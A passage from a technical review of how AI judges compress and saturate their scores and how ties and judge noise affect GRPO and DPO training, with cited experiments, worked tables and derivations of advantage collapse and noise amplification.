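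| Best of four, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, all pairs compared | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Direct comparison more than doubled recovery in the larger of the best-of-four tests, but Landesberg calls that result exploratory because almost none of the prompts had comparisons for all six possible pairs. In the two smaller tests, which covered every pair, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring and used about twice as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was 20.7% in one test and 79.8% in another, so the 40-prompt test was clearly not measuring the same thing as the main experiment. The firmest conclusion comes from individual pairs, and combining the comparisons into a good choice among four is a separate problem.

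The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation is not peculiar to GPT-5. Landesberg found it in five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
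| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The test that most resembles a GRPO group used four responses from one model to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, 69.4% of pairs tied, and recovery was 2.2%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few prompts.

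Landesberg didn't train a policy on any of these scores. Gondara and colleagues did train on theirs, but instead of reinforcement learning they used a simpler method, fine-tuning small models to imitate the responses that a judge rated highest. Training on selected responses generally beat training on random ones, but no scoring format clearly beat another, even though accept-or-reject verdicts produced far more ties than 0–100 scores. Models trained on the accept-or-reject selections did slightly worse than those trained on the 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small for the experiment to confirm. Imitation may tolerate ties better than GRPO because a response chosen at random from several good ones is still a good example.

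The probability-weighted average that Lee and colleagues used to get finer scores can also recover the lost information. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains why taking only the most likely score loses information. Suppose a judge gives one response a 90% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of a 10, and gives another a 55% chance of a 9 and a 45% chance of a 10. The most likely score is 9 for both, but the averages are 9.1 and 9.45.

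Girrbach and colleagues found that, across a range of benchmarks, the weighted average generally matched or beat ordinary scores at identifying the better of two responses, improving average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. For judges with unreliable probabilities, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's internal activations at the point where the score would appear. The probe detected differences in quality that the judge's probabilities did not reflect. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also reports that averaging over probabilities usually works better than taking a single score.

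Probabilities can bunch up too. When Girrbach and colleagues asked only whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Those scores correlated much more weakly with human and GPT-4 ratings.

Breaking ties helps only if the tie-breaks reflect quality. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 score each response five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the final choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the new differences in score evidently had little to do with which response was better.

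### When the responses deserve high scores

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages. Most of the scored texts were reference translations, summaries and answers written by people, which datasets use as examples of correct work. On a 1–5 scale, the average score was above 4.5 for answers to questions and for reference translations.

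To find out whether the judges were unable to give anything else, Mehrabi and colleagues had three of them score translations and summaries that AI systems had produced, mostly in African languages:

| Judge | Reference texts: mean | Spread (standard deviation) | System outputs: mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
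| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

The average scores fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points and the spread of scores grew by at least 60%. Much of the bunching therefore came from the texts, and a test on references alone would have overstated how much these judges compress their scores.

A wider spread doesn't prove that the scores are in the right order. On another set of system translations, the judges' scores had rank correlations of only 0.22 to 0.46 with human ratings, depending on the judge and prompt. The system outputs also varied widely in quality, whereas a policy's responses to one prompt may vary much less.

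In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, half of the solutions were wrong, yet the Qwen judges' scores still clustered near 10. A ceiling during training could reflect either situation. If the policy has mastered a prompt, its responses may really be equally good, and a judge that scores them differently is adding noise. A developer can find out which situation applies by giving the judge responses to the same kind of prompt, chosen because they are known to differ in quality.

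### Possible causes of compression

**Scoring in isolation.** Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges are generous because most responses look strong with nothing to compare them with. Landesberg's experiment with pairs fits this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the judge saw both responses and also had to name a winner instead of giving a number. A cleaner test would show the judge both responses and ask for a separate score for each. If the ties remained, the request for a number would be the more likely cause.

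**Round numbers.** The preference for multiples of five is well documented, but it explains only part of the compression. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a judge that used them equally would have 21 effective levels, at least twice as many as Gondara and colleagues measured. The judges must also have used a few of the round numbers more often than the rest. Nemotron rounded least, giving multiples of five 75% of the time compared with 96% for Qwen3.5, yet two of its scores were more likely to match (12% compared with 10%). Gondara and colleagues changed the scale but didn't test judges that were barred from using round numbers.

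**Leniency.** Several experiments comparing AI judges with human raters count against leniency as a general explanation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had AI judges mark 977 essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a 0–1000 scale. Only one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was more generous than the human markers, by 30 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below them. The judges still compressed their scores, on average giving the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points more than the human markers did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the markers overrated. But the averages show that judges can compress their scores without being generous.

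*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that three language models also avoided extreme scores when rating clinical cases from 0 to 5. They scored the lowest cases too high and the highest cases too low. Models trained on labelled examples of the task stayed close to the true scores, so the cases contained enough information to tell them apart. GPT-5 was also able to give the top score, since it wrongly gave a 5 to 26 cases whose true score was 4.

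Compression towards the middle reduces the differences that training relies on, but it doesn't create a ceiling. A ceiling also requires high scores, like those the Qwen judges gave. Leniency is therefore a better explanation of where some judges' scores bunch than of why they bunch. It varies from judge to judge and can depend on the prompt. In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32, for the same texts.

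### What to log in a training run

Four measurements, taken regularly during training, show whether a judge still distinguishes between responses and whether it does so consistently. The first three can be calculated from the scores that training already produces.

The saturation rate is the share of responses with the maximum score. The tie rate is the share of response pairs for one prompt with identical scores. A group of $G$ responses contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, or six for a group of four. Within-prompt variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their group's mean. On a 1–10 scale, four groups might look like this:

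| Scores in the group | Saturation rate | Tie rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10 | 25% | 0% | 0.0125 |
| 2, 6, 6, 10 | 25% | 17% | 8 |

The second group shows why the saturation rate isn't enough. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared 33 judge configurations with ratings by workers, Llama's scores were nearly constant at 8. Few of those scores would count as saturated, but a policy could learn almost nothing from them. The third group has no ties, so checking the tie rate wouldn't reveal a problem, but its scores are so close together that noise could easily determine their order.

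The developer should calculate these quantities within each group, then average the results. Two responses picked from the whole dataset usually answer different prompts, so they are less likely to tie than two responses to the same prompt. On Gondara and colleagues' 0–100 scale, the chance of a tie between two responses picked this way was 10–14%, while more than 40% of prompts had a tie for first place. An average can also hide a split between groups with large differences and groups with none, so it helps to log the share of groups with zero variance. For a rubric, the developer can count the saturated criteria, which are those that every response in the group meets.

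The fourth measurement is how consistently a judge scores the same response. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every response ten times and counted how often a score matched the most common one for that response. Scores from the most consistent judges matched 70–80% of the time, and scores from some others matched only 40–50% of the time. When most responses score between 7 and 9, a change of one point can reverse the order of two responses.

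A ceiling also produces perfect agreement, so comparing the noise with the differences between responses is more informative. If a judge scores each response twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the error variance. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.5, so the error variance is 0.25, and the total variance within groups is 0.35. (The total variance should be calculated by dividing the sum of squared distances in each group by $G-1$ instead of $G$.) Only the remaining 0.10 reflects stable differences between responses, so the reliability is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, the same as in the earlier example of compressed scores.

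A random sample of groups is enough for this check, but the second judgement has to use the same sampling settings as training. If those settings make the judge nearly deterministic, it will repeat its score whether or not that score is sound. In that case, small changes to the prompt's wording can show how easily the score changes.

A judge can also be consistently wrong, for instance by always favouring the longer response. Repeated judging counts such a preference as a real difference, so the developer also needs a small set of prompts for which people or a stronger judge have ranked several responses. The measured agreement with these rankings depends on how the statistic treats ties. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and the judge accepts A and B but rejects C. It has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the third. Kendall's tau-a, which includes the tied pair in the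 total, gives 0.67. The common variant tau-b adjusts for ties and gives 0.82, although a developer who picks at random between the two accepted responses would get A only half the time. In Gondara and colleagues' data, accept-or-reject verdicts had the highest tau-b of any answer format for two of the three judges, even though they left the top score tied in more than three quarters of the prompts.

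## What happens when every response gets the top score

When a judge gives every response in a group the same score, GRPO learns nothing from that group. The proof takes two lines. Let every reward equal the same number $c$:

$$\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{G\,c}{G} = c$$

$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = c - c = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly 0. If the developer has included a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, that penalty is then the only thing that updates the policy for that prompt.

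In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that when a program checked the answers to mathematics problems, 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards across six models. For one of the models, they also reported that every answer was wrong in 24.8% of groups and every answer was right in 15.2%. The usual loss and accuracy curves did not reveal the problem.

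Groups with only correct answers become more common as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight attempts right 43% of the time, and at a 99% success rate this rises to 92%. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports the same trend in models that operate phone apps. By the end of training, most groups had little variation in reward, and the problem was worst where the average reward was close to the maximum.

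### Why a heavier weight can't revive a saturated criterion

A rubric reward can vary even when some of its criteria don't. Suppose every response meets criterion $s$. Write $c_{ij}$ for the verdict on response $i$ under criterion $j$, and $W$ for the total weight. Then

$$r_i = \frac{w_s + \sum_{j \neq s} w_j\, c_{ij}}{W} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i - \bar r = \frac{\sum_{j \neq s} w_j\,(c_{ij} - \bar c_j)}{W}$$

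where a bar marks the group's average. The weight $w_s$ has disappeared from the top of the second fraction. It is still part of $W$, but $W$ only rescales the rewards, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

The medical rubric from earlier gave a weight of 1 to naming the diagnosis, 1 to recognising the emergency and 0.3 to mentioning the treatment. Here all four responses name the diagnosis, and the developer tries raising that criterion's weight to 10:

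| Response | Emergency | Treatment | Reward, diagnosis weight 1 | Reward, diagnosis weight 10 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.87 | 0.97 | +0.67 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.57 | 0.91 | −0.67 |
| D | No | No | 0.43 | 0.88 | −1.25 |

*RuACT* (2026) reports how often criteria were saturated while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. It counted 122,768 cases, each applying one criterion to a group of eight responses. Of these, 35.7% were saturated. In another 25.2%, no response met the criterion, so the scores canceled in the same way. A method that gave more weight to criteria with mixed verdicts raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.8 points over plain GRPO. Reweighting can therefore help a little by shifting influence among the criteria that still separate responses.

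Responses can differ in quality even when a criterion is saturated. In a separate test, a second judge scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it met the criterion, and its scores differed within the group for 71% of saturated criteria. That figure counts any difference, so some of the differences may be noise. Where they are real, a developer can recover them by splitting the criterion into finer ones, as described in "Harder criteria and harder prompts".

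### When another part of the reward takes over

Many rewards add something else to the quality score, such as a length penalty or a check on formatting. If the quality score is stuck, the other part decides the whole update. Let the quality score be $c$ for every response and the other part be $\lambda \ell_i$, where $\lambda$ is a positive weight:

$$A_i = \frac{(c + \lambda \ell_i) - (c + \lambda \bar\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda \ell)} = \frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\mathrm{std}(\ell)}$$

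Both $c$ and $\lambda$ have cancelled. Suppose a developer who wants slightly shorter answers subtracts 0.1 points for every 100 words. The table compares a judge that scores quality correctly with one that gives everything a 10.

| Response | Words | True quality | Reward, accurate judge | Advantage | Reward, stuck judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 6 | 5.8 | −1.41 | 9.8 | +1.41 |
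| B | 300 | 8 | 7.7 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| C | 300 | 8 | 7.7 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| D | 400 | 10 | 9.6 | +1.41 | 9.6 | −1.41 |

D's extra quality easily outweighs its extra length under the accurate judge, but under the stuck judge the advantages reverse, and the policy learns to write like its worst response. A length penalty one-tenth the size would produce exactly the same reversed advantages, because GRPO enlarges small differences, including judge noise, as the next section explains.

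An easy criterion can also determine the update. If all four responses name the diagnosis and recognise the emergency, but only two mention the treatment, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, even though mentioning the treatment is the least important criterion in the rubric. This does no harm if the responses really are otherwise equal, since the developer did want the treatment mentioned.

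Partial saturation is easy to miss because the total reward still varies. A developer who logs only the share of groups with zero variance won't see it, so each part of the reward needs its own log.

### A saturated judge in a coding experiment

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, recorded a judge's scores during training and found them almost all at the maximum. Their method, TraceLift, divides a programming task between two models. A planner writes out its reasoning, and an executor, which training leaves unchanged, turns the reasoning into a program. Tests then check the program. The planner's reward is

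$$r = 0.5 \times \text{pass} + 0.5 \times \text{quality} \times \text{uplift}$$

Pass is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Uplift is how much more often the executor succeeds with the reasoning than without it, estimated from three attempts with it and three without. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and normally comes from a reward model. Han and colleagues trained that model on sets of reasoning examples. Each set covers one problem and contains one sound example and several with planted mistakes.

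In one experiment, a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replaced the reward model and scored the reasoning against the same rubric. It gave 573 of 600 logged samples a quality score of 1.0, a saturation rate of 95.5%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four programming benchmarks. In the "tests only" run, the reward depended only on whether the program passed.

| Benchmark | Before training | Tests only | Prompted judge | Trained reward model |
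|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.90 | 70.12 | 67.07 | 72.56 |
| HumanEval+ | 60.37 | 61.59 | 62.20 | 64.02 |
| MBPP | 58.00 | 59.00 | 58.80 | 61.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.50 | 32.75 | 31.75 | 36.00 |
| Average over all problems | 50.49 | 52.28 | 51.54 | 54.89 |

Han and colleagues prove that a judge with a constant score adds nothing to the tests. If quality always equals $c$, the expected reward is

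$$0.5\,(1+c)\,p - 0.5\,c\,p_0$$

where $p$ is the executor's chance of success with the reasoning and $p_0$ its chance without. Since $p_0$ is the same for the whole group, GRPO favours whatever reasoning has the highest $p$, as it would with the tests alone. The results fit this prediction, since the prompted judge's average was within a point of the tests-only run.

The model trained with the prompted judge scored lower on HumanEval than it had before training, but this is weak evidence that the judge harmed it. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to three problems, and the same run improved on the other three benchmarks. The gap between this run and the one with the trained reward model is stronger evidence against the prompted judge because it appears on all four benchmarks.

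Saturation may not be the only cause of that gap. The reward model may also have been more accurate, because it had learned from examples of sound and flawed reasoning, while the judge had only a prompt. A cleaner test would compress the reward model's scores towards 1.0 and train again, or use a prompted judge that spreads its scores out. The logs also pool all 600 samples, so they don't show how many groups had identical scores.

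Another run in the same study shows that unsaturated scores aren't enough either. It kept the trained reward model but added the model's quality score to the test result without first multiplying that score by uplift. The average was 51.55, almost the same as with the saturated judge. Reasoning that read well could now earn a high reward even if it didn't help the executor.

### Ties in preference data

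DPO needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so a developer has to decide what to do with ties. Ties are common with rubrics too. *RuACT* found that, across 300 groups of eight responses, the original rubric gave both responses the same reward in about 34% of pairs.

The simplest choice is to drop the ties. If a judge scores four responses 10, 10, 10 and 4, three of the six pairs remain, and the response that scored 4 loses in each. The policy learns to avoid responses like that one, but not which of the other three is best. If all four responses score 10, the prompt produces no pairs. Dropping ties therefore removes the prompts where the policy scores highest and skews the training data towards those where it still does badly.

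A developer who wants to keep these prompts can pick winners at random, but half of the new labels will be wrong wherever the responses really differ. If a share $t$ of pairs tie and the judge is right about a share $a$ of the rest, the share of correct labels is

$$(1-t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}$$

If 60% of pairs are ties labelled at random and the judge is 80% accurate on the rest, only 62% of the labels are correct. The Bradley-Terry model converts a win rate $p$ into a reward gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$. If the tied pairs are otherwise like the rest, the learned gap falls from 1.39 at 80% to 0.49 at 62%, a reduction to about a third. Random labels therefore weaken the preference for better responses without reversing it on average. But each pair usually has only one label in training, and a large model may memorise the wrong ones.

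The developer could also count each tie as half a win for each response, which has the same average effect as labelling ties at random but adds no noise. DPO then pushes the two responses towards equal rewards. That is correct if they are equally good, but in Landesberg's experiment thousands of pairs tied even though the reference scores favoured one response.

### Skipping saturated groups

Several methods keep the scoring unchanged and change how the training algorithm handles groups of responses that all get the same score. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, so a group of perfect scores means that every answer is correct. An AI judge may give a whole group perfect scores only because it can't detect the mistakes in the responses.

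*DAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and its university partners, introduces dynamic sampling, which discards any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and generates new groups until the batch is full. Without this step, saturated groups take up places in the batch but contribute nothing to the update, making it smaller and more sensitive to noise. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes to GRPO, and adding it raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

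He and colleagues separated the effect of discarding uniform groups from that of replacing them. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, plain GRPO scored 65.0%, discarding uniform groups raised this to 67.1%, and also replacing them raised it to 68.3%. The difference between the last two scores is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Replacement increased the computation needed to generate responses by 80%.

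Dynamic sampling spends the computing budget on prompts where the reward still varies, but it doesn't recover any information about the responses it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this method for biasing training towards problems of medium difficulty. When the policy almost always or almost never solves a problem, the responses in its group are likely to all get the same reward, so the software usually discards the group.

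The method has worked on one judged task, medical questions, where *RuACT* used a version of it to raise the average score on two benchmarks from 45.6 to 47.8. But the rubric in that experiment still gave different scores to the responses in about two-thirds of pairs. Suppose a judge gives the top score to 95.5% of responses, as in the TraceLift experiment, and its scores are independent. Then all eight responses would get the top score in 69% of groups of eight, and the software would have to generate more than three groups for each one it kept. In about 85% of the kept groups, only one response would have missed the top score. If the judge scored that response too low by mistake, training on the group would push the policy the wrong way.

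Which groups are discarded also depends on which part of the reward the rule checks. *DAPO* adds a penalty for very long answers to the reward for correctness, but it checks only correctness when discarding groups. It therefore discards a group of correct answers even if their length penalties differ. A rule that checked the total reward would keep that group, and the length penalty alone would determine which of its answers training favors.

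### Learning from saturated groups

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tried to learn from the groups that *DAPO* throws away. They kept only those mathematics problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, about 4,300 in total, and trained on nothing else. They then tested ways of restoring differences in reward. These are average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following:

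| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Add deliberately wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Add correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Add a reward model's score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Add a judge's score for reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Add a judge's score for originality | 27.97 | 35.11 |
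| Add three imaginary scores of zero | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Plain GRPO helped a little even though every problem had started out saturated, probably because the policy still made occasional mistakes in new attempts.

The best method prompted the policy to write wrong solutions, which replaced two of the eight responses. Another method changed only the final answer of a correct solution. This also created a contrast between right and wrong, but the policy learned to avoid sound reasoning, and the method did worse than plain GRPO on both models. This is good evidence that restoring differences in reward is not enough and that the content of the rejected responses matters.

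Three of the other methods show partial saturation. Once every answer is correct, any score added to the correctness reward determines the whole update. When that score measured how much a solution differed from the rest of the group, the larger model became slightly worse than before training. Compared with plain GRPO, the judge's score for reasoning helped the smaller model but slightly hurt the larger one. The reward model's score was the only one of the three that helped both models.

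Adding imaginary zeros doesn't show which response is better. If eight responses each score 1 and the software adds two zeros, the mean falls to 0.8 and the standard deviation becomes 0.4, so every real response gets an advantage of +0.5. The policy becomes more likely to write all of them. Yang and colleagues found that this helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one, for every number of zeros they tried. He and colleagues used a similar method with imaginary scores spread between 0 and 1. When they applied it only to all-correct groups, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.6% to 60.8%. Reinforcing every response in a group is at least defensible when a program has confirmed the answers, but with a lenient judge it would reinforce the mistakes the judge missed.

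Using deliberately bad responses is more promising for judged tasks, because the developer knows which response is meant to be worse without asking the judge. The software would have to assign the low reward itself, since a saturated judge might give the bad response a 10 too. Even then, the policy would learn only to prefer its ordinary responses to the bad ones. It wouldn't learn to favor the best ordinary responses, because they would all still get the same reward. Yang and colleagues tested the method only on problems with checkable answers.

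### Adding random noise

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a small random number, typically between −0.05 and 0.05, to every reward. This gives a group with identical scores some variation, which GRPO then enlarges. If four responses all score 10 and the random numbers are 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are about as large as the advantages in a group whose responses differ in quality, but their order is random.

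The noise changes the policy without adding information. Each response in a uniform group is equally likely to receive a positive or negative push, so the average push is zero. Wei and colleagues prove, similarly, that the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged for any group, but their proof applies to the raw rewards, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The method still improved results on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.6% on MATH and from 89.1% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training with noise for 1,000 steps matched or beat training without it for 9,000. Wei and colleagues attribute the gains to steadier updates and wider exploration. This is plausible for mathematics, where other groups contain both right and wrong answers and can correct a policy that has drifted, but few such groups remain if a judge saturates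 on nearly every prompt.

Wei and colleagues also added noise to the continuous scores of a reward model trained on human preferences, and found no discernible effect on speed or accuracy. They didn't test a judge that gives only whole numbers, whose scores are more like the mathematics reward than like these continuous scores.

An experiment in *RuACT* shows that extra variation in rewards can mislead on a judged task. It added finer sub-criteria to the rubric's saturated criteria, but shuffled them so that they no longer matched. The share of response pairs with different rewards rose from 66% to 90%, but agreement with a separate judge about which response was better fell from 57.7% to 53.6%, counting ties as half right.

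## How small score differences turn judge noise into large updates

In GRPO, a group of responses with identical scores provides no learning signal, but a group whose scores barely differ produces a full-sized update. Suppose a judge scores four responses 9.8, 9.9, 9.9 and 10.0. The mean is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 2, 6, 6 and 10 would give the same advantages.

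The two groups match for the same reason that rescaling 1–10 scores to run from 0 to 1 leaves the advantages unchanged. If a judge always gives bad responses 9.8 and good ones 10.0, GRPO undoes the compression, and the policy learns as well as it would from the full scale. But real judges also make random errors, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges those too.

### An update made only of noise

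If a judge scores eight equally good responses, each should get a 10, but suppose each has an independent 10% chance of getting a 9 by mistake. All eight get a 10 in $0.9^8$, or 43%, of such groups. In the other 57%, the scores differ, so GRPO changes the policy even though no response is better than another.

| Number of 9s | Share of groups | Advantage of each 9 | Advantage of each 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
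| 0 | 43.0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 38.3% | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 14.9% | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 3.3% | −1.29 | +0.77 |

If one of eight responses scores 9 and the rest score 10, the mean is 9.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the 9 gets an advantage of −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65. In any group with unequal scores, the squared advantages add up to the number of responses, here eight. A group that differs only by noise therefore affects the policy as strongly as a group with real differences. The paper introducing Pref-GRPO, a method covered in "Forced ranking and pairwise comparison", calls this an "illusory advantage".

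The ceiling makes the noise one-sided, because the judge can score a perfect response too low but not too high. A few good responses get a large negative advantage, and the rest get a small positive one. Larger groups make this worse. With 16 responses, 81% of groups contain at least one mistaken 9, and a response with the only 9 in its group has an advantage of −3.87.

Over many groups these pushes cancel, since every response is equally likely to get the stray 9. Until then, they interfere with the useful updates. Suppose the policy has mastered 80 of the 100 prompts in a batch, and the responses to the other 20 differ in quality. About 46 of the mastered prompts will produce updates from noise alone, more than twice as many as the 20 useful ones. Dynamic sampling would discard the other 34 mastered prompts but keep these 46, because the scores within each group aren't identical.

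### Separating quality from noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give the general result. They write each reward as true quality plus an error, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. If quality has variance $V$ within the group and the error has variance $\tau^2$, the rewards have a variance of about $V + \tau^2$, and the advantage splits into two parts:

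$$A_i \approx \frac{f_i - \bar f}{\sqrt{V + \tau^2}} + \frac{\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{V + \tau^2}}$$

The second part is noise, with a typical size of $\tau/\sqrt{V+\tau^2}$. This is small when quality varies a lot, but it approaches 1 as $V$ shrinks towards zero, however small $\tau$ is. The table compares two prompts where the judge's errors have the same standard deviation, 0.5 points.

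| | Quality varies by 2 points | Quality varies by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Typical quality part, with division | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Typical noise part, with division | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Typical quality part, without division | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Typical noise part, without division | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The division gives both prompts the same influence, although almost everything the second contributes is noise. Without it, the second prompt would have about a quarter of the first one's influence. The division doesn't change the ratio of quality to noise for either prompt.

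Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean, and errors that are independent and normally distributed, the chance of the right sign is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{V}/\tau}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $G$ is the number of responses and $\Phi$ is again the area under the standard normal curve. These are the values for groups of eight:

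| Spread of quality divided by spread of errors | Share of squared advantages due to noise | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 58% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

The earlier example of compressed scores, with a reliability of 0.29, has a ratio of 0.63 and a 75% chance of the right sign. Responses closer to the mean are less likely to get the right sign. The formula is only approximate near a ceiling, where errors are mostly downward.

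Sampling more responses per prompt helps, but slowly. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower limit on the error in the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in the model's parameters that would raise its expected reward fastest. Let $g$ be the true gradient for a prompt, $\hat g$ the estimate from $G$ responses, and $s$ the gradient of a response's log-probability. For advantages without the division,

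$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\tau^2}{G}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s \rVert^2$$

They also show that the true gradient is small when rewards vary little. Their version uses the variance of the recorded rewards, which includes the noise. But the errors average to zero for every response and so drop out of the true gradient, which means the same argument works with $V$ alone. Combining the two results gives

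$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\text{typical error in } \hat g} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{G\,V}}{\tau}$$

For the prompt whose responses vary by 0.1 points, the right-hand side is 0.57 with eight responses. The typical error is then at least 1.8 times as large as the gradient, and making the two equal would take at least 25 responses.

### How noisy judges are

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response, on a 1–10 scale. They used Kendall's W to measure how consistently the 16 rounds ranked the responses. W is 1 if every round gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of rounds. They conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

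The standard deviation of the scores for a single response reached about 4.5 points. This is close to the maximum possible on this scale, which would occur if about half the scores were 1s and half were 10s.

A judge can also give identical scores to identical text and still be noisy. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, with the judges set to always pick the most probable word. They scored each plan five times unchanged and then scored 55 versions that presented the same plan differently, for example by discussing the travellers in another order. Gemini 3 Flash gave every unchanged plan the same score each time, so its variance was zero. Across the reworded versions, the variance was as high as 1.72. Changing only the order of the travellers moved one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for that plan ranged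 from 3.5 to 8.3 under the same kind of change.

A policy's responses to the same prompt also differ in presentation, so a judge's preference for a certain order of topics would create differences in reward.

Neither experiment used scores that were mostly at a ceiling. Noise may also shrink near a ceiling, since scores have less room to vary. Zheng and colleagues found that scores for the worst plans varied less as the number of travellers grew, and they suspect a floor effect. But less noise doesn't help GRPO if the score differences that reflect quality have shrunk just as much.

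### Removing the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this and also changes how response length affects the update. The lone 9 then has an advantage of −0.875 instead of −2.65, while the 10 in the group scored 2, 6, 6 and 10 goes from +1.41 to +4. The noisy group still changes the policy but has much less influence.

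Li and colleagues tested this change on its own. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 everyday chat prompts, with eight responses each and a reward model as the source of the scores. GPT-4o judged the first two measures below:

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
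| NoveltyBench, number of distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured diverse responses. Across the three rewards and five measures, removing the division improved 14 of the 15 results. This is good evidence that the division can hurt. However, they didn't measure the noise, so the link to noise comes only from their derivation.

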